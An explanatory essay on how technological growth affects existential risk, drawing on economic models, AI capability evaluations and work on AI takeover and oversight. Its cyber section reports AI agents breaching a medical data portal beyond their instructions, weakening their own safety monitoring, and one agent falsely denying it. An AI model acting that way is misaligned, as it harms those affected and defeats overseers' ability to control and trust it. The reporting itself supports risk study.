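Any constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. As *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out, indefinite survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, a hazard of 0.1% a year that halves every fifty years adds up to 0.072 over all future time, which gives about a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, the total is infinite and catastrophe is still certain.

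Natural events contribute very little to the risk of human extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of them causing extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. If the total risk is much higher, people are causing most of it, and the question is how it changes as their technology advances.

### State risk and step risk

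In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. *Step risk* comes from making a particular advance, however long the advance takes. Bostrom compares step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

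State risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, getting through the period in 25 years instead of 50 lowers the total chance from 39% to 22%. Delaying a step changes step risk only if the wait makes the step more or less dangerous.

Delaying a technology can lower its step risk but adds state risk. Suppose that building some technology carries a one-off step risk of catastrophe of 5%, and that once built it removes a state risk of 0.2% a year. Waiting ten years adds about 2 percentage points of state risk, so the delay reduces total risk only if it brings the step risk below about 3%.

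### Drawing from an urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of good luck. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states can readily produce. Nobody could have known this before physicists worked out the details. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between sheets of glass.

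The argument assumes that the urn contains a black ball within reach, and that people will keep drawing and can't un-invent what they have drawn. It also assumes that the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing great harm, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and some of the world's billions of people would use a ruinous weapon. Bostrom concludes that continued technological development would then make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves this condition.

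If every invention has the same 0.1% chance of ruining civilisation, a thousand inventions bring a 63% chance of ruin. A safe record so far is only modestly reassuring. If we start with no view about what share of inventions are ruinous, and treat past and future inventions alike, then after a thousand safe inventions the chance that the next thousand are all safe is still only about half. The record may be even weaker evidence than this suggests, because a civilisation that had made a ruinous invention might not have survived to examine its record.

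However, the chance of drawing a black ball need not stay the same. If it halved with each draw, the total risk would never exceed twice the risk of the first draw. Some inventions also protect against others, as vaccines and disease monitoring do against engineered viruses. An invention that would be a black ball today might therefore be only a grey one in a better-defended world.

People can also choose which technologies to develop first, for instance vaccines before the tools for making new viruses. In a 1955 essay quoted in Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that this could work for long. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be quite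 valuable if AI is about to transform society.

A harder objection is that nobody has shown that a black ball exists. Physics didn't allow an easily made nuclear bomb, so that example shows only that people didn't know in advance whether one was possible. The remedy is also dangerous, because preventing every possible misuse could take worldwide surveillance and a very powerful global authority, which might itself become a permanent tyranny.

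### A hazard that rises along the hyperbola

The following illustration doesn't come from any published model. It combines the hyperbola for AI research with an invented hazard rate. Let capability A start at 1 and reach infinity at the date t*, with growth exponent ε, and let the hazard rate be

h = h₀ × A^γ

Here h₀ is the hazard at the start, and γ (gamma) measures how steeply the hazard rises with capability. If γ is 0, the hazard stays constant, and if γ is 1, the hazard doubles whenever capability doubles.

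On the hyperbola, A equals (1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), so the hazard at time t is h₀ × (1 − t/t*)^(−γ/ε). If γ is less than ε, adding this up until the blow-up date gives

H = h₀ × t* / (1 − γ/ε)

If γ is at least ε, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to come before the singularity. When the two are equal, for example, the hazard doubles each time the remaining time halves. The period between one halving and the next therefore always adds the same amount to H, and there are infinitely many such periods before the singularity.

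The table uses ε = 0.39, Chan and colleagues' estimate for AI research. It assumes a blow-up after 16.65 months and a starting hazard of 1% a year. Research runs ten times as fast after 15 months, when capability is about 370 times its starting level. The last column assumes that capability stops there for good.

| γ | Chance of catastrophe by the tenfold pace | By the blow-up | Average wait for catastrophe after a stop at the tenfold pace |
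|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 100 years |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 5.8% | 17 years |
| 0.39 | 3.1% | 100% | 10 years |
| 1 | 27% | 100% | 3 months |

The 100% chance of catastrophe for γ = 0.39 is correct but means little in practice. It reaches 50% only about nine quadrillionths of a second before the blow-up, when capability is a 56-digit number. The certainty comes entirely from the part of the curve that no real technology could follow. If capability stopped at a million times its starting level, the chance of catastrophe by then would be about 7%.

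If capability has a ceiling, catastrophe is therefore no longer certain while capability is still rising. But the hazard then stays at the level it has reached, so a catastrophe will happen sooner or later unless something else reduces the hazard.

Suppose instead that risk depends only on the advances made, and that each doubling of capability carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Reaching the tenfold pace takes about eight and a half doublings, so the chance of catastrophe before then is 8%, whether the doublings take fifteen months or fifteen years. A blow-up would require infinitely many doublings, so catastrophe would again be certain to come first. But under this assumption, the risk ends if capability reaches a ceiling. If that ceiling is a million times the starting level, there are only about 20 doublings, and the total risk for all time is 18%.

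Nobody has measured γ or the risk per doubling. Either could be negative over some range if greater capability helped defence more than attack.

### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same distinction but ask whether an extinction-level catastrophe *ever* happens. They start with pure state risk, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The accumulated hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Faster growth shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total, even though dangerous levels arrive sooner. If the total is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely.

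In this setting, stagnation is the worst choice because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might then be much lower than it is today, but people would again have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century.

So far, nothing in the model suggests that advanced technology will ever be safe. The authors therefore add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety:

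h = k × A^p × x^q

A is now the level of technology, k is a constant, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, so they consume A × x. The model requires q to be larger than p, which means a society could lower its hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. If q were not larger than p, only a fall in consumption towards zero could save the society.

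A poor society in the model spends nothing on safety, because extra consumption is worth so much to it, and its hazard rises as its technology advances. As it gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's welfare, and they have more to lose by dying. At some point the government starts to cut x, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

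In the model, the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to survive indefinitely only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. Economists measure how quickly with a coefficient, θ (theta). If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare has an upper limit. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if θ is above 1. The model uses 1.5, a value from the macroeconomics literature.

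In their worked example, which starts in 1949, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard (the annual chance of catastrophe) is now about 0.1%. The hazard peaks around 2049 and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year, while consumption grows by 0.8% a year. From today, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%.

If technology in the model jumps ten years ahead overnight, the yearly hazard immediately rises by 22%, but the world skips a decade of exposure to risk, and its chance of lasting survival rises by 0.7 percentage points. Over the next ten years alone, however, the jump raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1.1% to 1.3%. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether the jump is good, depending on whether they care about the next decade or all future time.

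The example shows the direction of the effect rather than its size. The 0.1% hazard is often quoted from the Stern Review of climate economics, and some other values were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, which they call transition risk. They assume the hazard is proportional to the speed of technological growth raised to a power z. If z is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed, so acceleration doesn't change the total risk. If z is above 1, making several advances at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. Acceleration then raises the total risk, at least if policy doesn't respond.

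Once an ideal government has begun to give up consumption for safety, the threshold for z rises from 1 to 1 + q/(θ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the worked example. But this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures that each laboratory needs separately, such as protective equipment. The paper calls its model "in no sense a thorough study" of step risk.

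If all risk came from new advances, a complete halt would be safest. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the world already contains risky technology, so the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They also say that the safest growth rate can be finite, so growth can be too fast. The business blog 2PM (*Strategy*, 2026) quotes this passage, but goes too far in taking the paper to show that slowing down is misguided.

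Suppose, for example, that a stretch of technological progress takes 50 years at today's pace, with a state risk of 0.2% a year. Suppose also that step risk adds 0.025 to H at today's pace and 0.05 at twice that pace.

| Pace | H from state risk | H from step risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 19% |
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.025 | 12% |
| Twice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
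| Four times | 0.025 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Ten times | 0.01 | 0.25 | 23% |

In this example, both slowing down and speeding up tenfold are more dangerous than today's pace. So evidence that somewhat faster growth would be safer isn't evidence that an intelligence explosion would be safer.

### Policy failures that reverse the result

The case for acceleration is weaker if safety doesn't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard is A/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard H is 2, and the chance of lasting survival is 14%. If technology grows slightly faster than 1 + t, H is infinite, so acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Something like this could happen if AI sped up research tenfold while laws and treaties took as long as before.

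Governments may not behave like the one in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years, about 0.06% of world consumption, would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 5%. If they are right, a government that cared even moderately about its citizens' lives would already be spending the money.

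Competition is one reason why it might not. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early version of the work argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models similar competition between firms trying to build artificial general intelligence. It finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

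A society might also endanger itself by fixing its priorities too early. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if powerful AI systems have their values locked in before anyone recognises that consumption is linked to extinction risk, those systems may underestimate the risk and never adopt measures to reduce it.

Thorstad raised a different objection to an earlier version of the model, which assumed that consumption drives the risk. A forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* describes his objection that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology instead. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and the authors believe this answers him. It does answer his point about what causes the risk, but the fall in risk still depends on governments responding well.

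Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would reverse their conclusion. They also stress that their model is not an argument against regulation, because growth in the model makes the world safer mainly by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

### How much risk a singularity would be worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In the paper's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses when to stop using AI.

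If consumption grows 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). How soon this ratio reaches ten depends on θ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold drops to five, which the United States has already passed, so it should never start. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

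In the second model, a single gamble on AI either kills everyone at once or brings an immediate singularity with infinite consumption. With θ at 2, welfare per year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, which equals 1 today. Infinite consumption therefore raises welfare only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway. Discounted at 2% a year, the whole future is worth 325 with ordinary growth and 350 with the singularity. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 25/350, or about 7%. With θ at 3, it is 2.6%. With θ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing.

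Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 30% with θ at 2 and 27% with θ at 3, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. However, in the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends all future generations, should accept less risk.

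The gamble also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

### When some discoveries are dangerous

Clancy uses forecasts to estimate the risks in this trade-off, instead of inventing them. He asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for one year. He assumes that biology will at some point let small groups make viruses far deadlier than natural ones, starting a "time of perils", and that a one-year pause in science would delay that period by a year.

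The dangers spread faster than the benefits. An engineered virus could spread around the world within months, but Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. Once the benefits arrive, one year of science permanently raises incomes by about 0.25% and also lengthens lives.

He bases his estimates of the dangers on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated long-term risks and revised their forecasts. He works out what each group's answers imply about the time of perils, which he dates to about 2038. The pause would be better if the long-term future, after some break with present trends, were worth more than the value in the last row of the table.

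| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added yearly risk of death for each person | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Break-even value of the long-term future, in years of today's world welfare | about 19,000 | about 95 |

If we leave extinction aside, science is clearly worthwhile on both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. Its benefits outweigh the deaths unless the added risk exceeds about 0.13% a year, more than three times the experts' figure. In the version of the model with more realistic health gains, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good on the superforecasters' figures, and 48 times as much on the experts', as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

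When extinction is taken into account, whether to prefer the pause depends on how much one values the distant future. Under the experts' forecast, anyone who values it at more than about a century of today's world welfare should prefer the pause. Under the superforecasters' forecast, that threshold is about 200 times as high.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But both extinction figures depend on his assumptions as well as the forecasts, and there were only 14 biosecurity experts. Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than other groups, which matters because Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

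Clancy disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly about what faster progress brings forward. In their basic model, it brings forward both the danger and the safer world beyond it, while in Clancy's main model an extra year of science brings forward only the danger. Clancy assumes that the time of perils ends when something like advanced AI transforms society, which has a fixed chance of happening each year however fast science goes. If faster science also brought that transformation a year closer, the time of perils would be no longer than before, and most of the case for the pause would disappear.

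## AI catastrophes that need less than an intelligence explosion

Clancy's time of perils would begin when small groups could make deadly viruses, and AI might help them do that without causing an intelligence explosion. If the level of AI capability that is enough for this kind of catastrophe is lower than the level that counts as a singularity, and capability rises steadily, AI will reach the catastrophe level first.

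The argument is valid, but it proves only that the danger comes first. A catastrophe comes first only if a dangerous level of capability exists below the singularity, somebody or something turns that capability into harm, and defences don't keep pace. The harm must also happen before capability reaches the level of a singularity, so the time between the two levels matters.

### The time between danger and singularity

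On the hyperbola, the growth rate is m^ε times its starting value when capability is m times its starting level, and the time left until the blow-up shrinks by the same factor:

time left = t* × m^(−ε)

Li and colleagues' figures are an ε of 0.39 and a blow-up 16.65 months after full automation. With these figures, if AI becomes dangerous at ten times its starting capability, it would reach that level about 6.8 months before the blow-up. The gap would be 2.8 months for a danger level of a hundred times the starting capability, and 1.1 months for a thousand times.

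If AI systems become dangerous before they can fully automate AI research, the danger begins earlier, and the gap between it and a singularity also includes the time it takes to reach full automation.

Defining the singularity as a million times the starting capability, instead of infinite capability, shortens each gap by only about two days. A much lower threshold can put the singularity before the danger level. For example, if a tenfold research pace counts as a singularity, we should expect it at about 370 times the starting capability, before a danger level of a thousand times.

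The slower capability grows, the more time passes between when AI could first cause a catastrophe and when a singularity occurs. In the table, every path starts at the same growth rate, and the singularity is the point where capability reaches a million times its starting level. The last column uses an illustrative hazard rate of 10% a year once capability reaches ten times its starting level.

| Growth | From 10 times to a million | From 1,000 times to a million | Chance of catastrophe between 10 times and a million |
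|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, ε = 0.39 | 6.7 months | 1 month | 5% |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 0.2 | 18 months | 6 months | 14% |
| ε = 0.39 with a three-month delay | 27 months | 11 months | 20% |
| Exponential | 75 months | 45 months | 46% |

The third row comes from solving Li and colleagues' delayed equation step by step. The gap would also widen if each round of improvement had a minimum length.

A very fast explosion might therefore finish before a catastrophe happens, even though it passes the danger level along the way. Slow growth leaves more time for something to go wrong, but also more time for people to respond. If better defences halved the hazard every year, the chance of catastrophe on the exponential path would fall from 46% to 13%.

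### Whether a dangerous level exists

People built nuclear weapons with ordinary human intelligence. So with enough resources, causing a catastrophe can't require more intelligence than a large team of human experts has. It is still uncertain how far AI can make up for a lack of the money, materials and institutions that such a team needs.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effect on the world depends on its intelligence, its access to tools and resources, its authority to act and its links with other systems. A fairly limited system could do great damage if many essential services relied on it and all failed in the same way. They conclude that serious risks don't require superintelligence, but that nobody has demonstrated a complete route from moderately capable AI to extinction or another permanent disaster.

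A catastrophe that sets growth back by decades would be easier to cause than one from which people could never recover, but several things could still prevent it. Testing might reveal the AI's dangerous ability, developers might restrict the system, governments might block its release, someone might stop an attack under way, or society might contain the damage.

If five barriers each had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, all of them would fail only once in 3,125 cases. But barriers can share a weakness. A company that misjudges what its model can do may test it badly, restrict it too little and miss the warning signs. If one such mistake defeats every barrier, the chance that they all fail rises to one in five. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and these figures are only an example. The example suggests why people who agree about each barrier can still disagree enormously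 about the total risk.

### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use the best AI models of the day, without the usual safety filters.

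Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

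This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Five beginners managed the core tasks with only the internet, so the knowledge was already available.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the model is about a year newer and Anthropic was judging what it could do, not counting novices who finished the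 work.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams wrote reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but doubts that this kind of test would give warning of a sudden leap in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because the score could stay low until somebody found a way around the model's weaknesses, and then jump.

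Some people do try to misuse the models. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The safeguards evidently caught something, but we can't tell from the blocked users how much misuse went unnoticed.

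This is still a long way from a catastrophe. Helping people make known weapons increases the number who could attempt an attack, but most attempts would fail or stay local. The ability to design something much worse than existing pathogens matters more for the risk of a global disaster, and Anthropic's assessment is that its models don't yet have it.

### Cyberattacks and agents that exceed their instructions

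Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so AI capabilities lead to harm more directly. When Anthropic released the first of these models in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5 to cause "serious damage" if it had no safeguards. The public version therefore passes some requests to a weaker model. "Serious damage" is much less than a halt to civilisation's growth. An attack on power or communications would cause such a halt only if the damage outlasted every attempt at repair.

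AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have also caused harm that nobody requested. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

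Two later cases are more worrying, though they caused less visible harm. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

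None of these agents came close to causing a catastrophe, and the 19 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. The monitoring cases matter because monitoring is one of the barriers that should stop a much more capable system from causing harm. If an agent removes it by accident today, a later one could do so when the consequences would be worse.

In the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those whose goals differ from what people intend) from "very low" to "low". Similar disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a limit of its assessment, which is that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

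### Harm that accumulates

Many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this *accumulative* risk and distinguishes it from *decisive* risk, which comes from an abrupt event such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

The size of the final shock matters less than the state of the society it hits. A failure in one company's software might normally stay within that company. But if banks, hospitals and government all depend on related systems, the failure can spread from one to the next, and the problems in each can make the others' worse. A society that has come to depend on such systems might not survive a failure that it could have survived ten years earlier.

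Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. It takes more than a decade to unfold, so a 17-month intelligence explosion that started in the next few years would be over first.

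*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs neither a shock nor a sudden gain in capability. The paper argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well partly because they can't function without them. Workers can strike, governments need taxpayers, and firms sell mostly to consumers who earn wages. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

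If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. Wages make up less of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what it produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to regain power by voting.

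In the milder version, people stay rich while losing control. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction without any AI system planning it.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require machines that outcompete people at almost everything, including making decisions and providing companionship. Some forecasters would already call that a singularity. People might lose real control before superintelligence arrives without anyone being able to say when, because they would lose influence gradually. Whether the catastrophe comes first therefore also depends on how much loss of influence counts as one.

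Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. As Jedlička reads them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted, regulated or redirected new technology. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop this, and answer that companies' growing power would undermine each attempt. That might happen, but it depends on whether companies' power would outweigh public resistance, and neither paper measures the strength of either. Widespread job losses would probably provoke fierce opposition long before workers had lost all their bargaining power.

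Opposing AI development could be dangerous. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. It resembles a bank run, in which customers who fear that a sound bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. In a more dangerous example from Chan and colleagues, an international conflict could start just because one country appears likely to gain a decisive lead in AI. Such a war could begin with no AI beyond what exists today, even if the feared lead were impossible.

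### Whether a growth explosion requires a takeover

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out the possible futures as a tree with four branching points. Will AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than people? If so, will it take over the important decisions? Will its goals then conflict with human flourishing? And if they don't at first, will it be impossible to correct them later? If the chances of "yes" at these points are p₁ to p₄, then

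p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, the total probability is 19%. Growiec and Prettner also invent values that reproduce various experts' published estimates, from below 0.01% to above 95%. Nobody has asked the experts for the separate probabilities, so the exercise can't show where they disagree.

An AI takeover can be voluntary. Firms and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time, because those that keep slower human decision-makers lose to competitors. Growiec and Prettner think a true growth explosion would be impossible without such a takeover, because people would otherwise slow everything down.

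In their tree, an irreversible loss of human control always comes before the growth explosion, even in the happy ending where the AI makes everyone rich. Catastrophe therefore comes first if any permanent loss of control counts as one. If only harm counts, the order depends on what the AI does, and the harm may come long after the explosion.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways AI could go wrong. The AI might not care about people, might leave out something they need, or might pursue something that kills them. It might keep an economy growing while side effects, from pollution to a loss of purpose, slowly raise the risk of extinction. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it. In the first case people die at once, but in the others humanity could survive for years.

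Their tree doesn't fully test the threshold argument, because they treat every future without an AI takeover as free of existential risk from AI, though they acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk. Their claim about explosions also depends on a demanding definition. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in AI research, the research could approach ten times its old speed while people stayed in charge.

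### The race between capability and oversight

Even a dangerous level of capability might do no harm if people could monitor and control the systems well enough. Li and colleagues model this as a race. A fixed share θ (theta) of the automated workforce does oversight research, and the rest improves capability:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

A is capability and S is the quality of oversight. For capability, the exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents λ_S and β_S measure the same things for oversight, which has its own growth exponent, ε_S = λ_S − β_S.

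If oversight has kept level with capability, so that S equals A, oversight's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(ε_S) and capability's is proportional to A^ε. As A rises, the growth rate with the larger exponent increases relative to the other, so oversight eventually falls behind if ε_S is smaller than ε and gets ahead if it is larger. The share θ only multiplies the growth rates by constants, so it doesn't affect which ends up ahead unless the exponents are equal, in which case θ determines the final ratio of S to A.

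In the worst case, λ_S is smaller than ε. Oversight then approaches a finite level while capability goes to infinity.

These results describe the approach to a blow-up, but devoting a fixed share of the workforce to oversight can make a very large difference before then. Suppose ε is 0.39 and ε_S is 0.19, because λ_S is 1.2 and β_S is the same as β. Raising oversight's share from 10% to 50% then makes oversight grow about sixteen times as fast relative to capability, and capability would have to rise roughly a millionfold before that advantage disappeared. It would also delay the blow-up, which would come after 16.65 months if everyone worked on capability but after about 44 months if half the workforce worked on oversight.

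Moving a growing share of the workforce to other work can prevent the blow-up in capability. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, capability grows only exponentially if 47% of the workforce has moved by the time capability reaches ten times its starting level, and 85% by the time it reaches a thousand times.

But oversight can still fall behind. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, almost all researchers eventually move from capability work to oversight, so capability grows only exponentially. However, ideas for oversight get harder to find twice as quickly as ideas for capability, so oversight grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. If both start at 1, oversight has reached about 140 when capability reaches 10,000.

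Slowing capability growth to an exponential rate therefore isn't enough if oversight research has poor returns. Nobody has measured those returns, and the ratio of S to A may be the wrong thing to watch. Oversight might only need to be good enough to stop certain actions, whatever the ratio. Or it might be inadequate from the start, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about their own version of this gap, and then keeping pace wouldn't help.

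### Decades of problems in a few years

Laws, treaties and elections also have to keep up with technological change, and they depend on people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI which can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability becomes ten times as efficient and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold. Once the AI workforce is as productive as the human one, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now, even if these trends only continued at their current pace.

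This argument doesn't depend on the feedback equation, because a single decade of fast progress doesn't require growth to be accelerating toward a singularity. But the trends would have to continue after AI matches human researchers. The need for experiments would also slow some fields, such as drug development, much more than mathematics.

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

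People wouldn't speed up along with technology, so the effect would be like a century of technological progress at its normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New weapons, surveillance that could entrench a dictatorship, and disputes over the rights of digital minds might all arrive while governments were still discussing the first of them. A hurried decision could lead to catastrophe even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

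MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all of these problems to a friendly superintelligence. Some of the problems would arrive before it existed, and some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are possible only while nobody yet knows who will hold it. They claim that fast progress requires preparation, not that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

### How AI could strengthen defence

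AI also helps the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders its strongest cybersecurity models, which it says they used to secure critical software. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company still restricts the less guarded version of its latest model, but organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want similar investment in AI tools that help governments predict, negotiate and decide.

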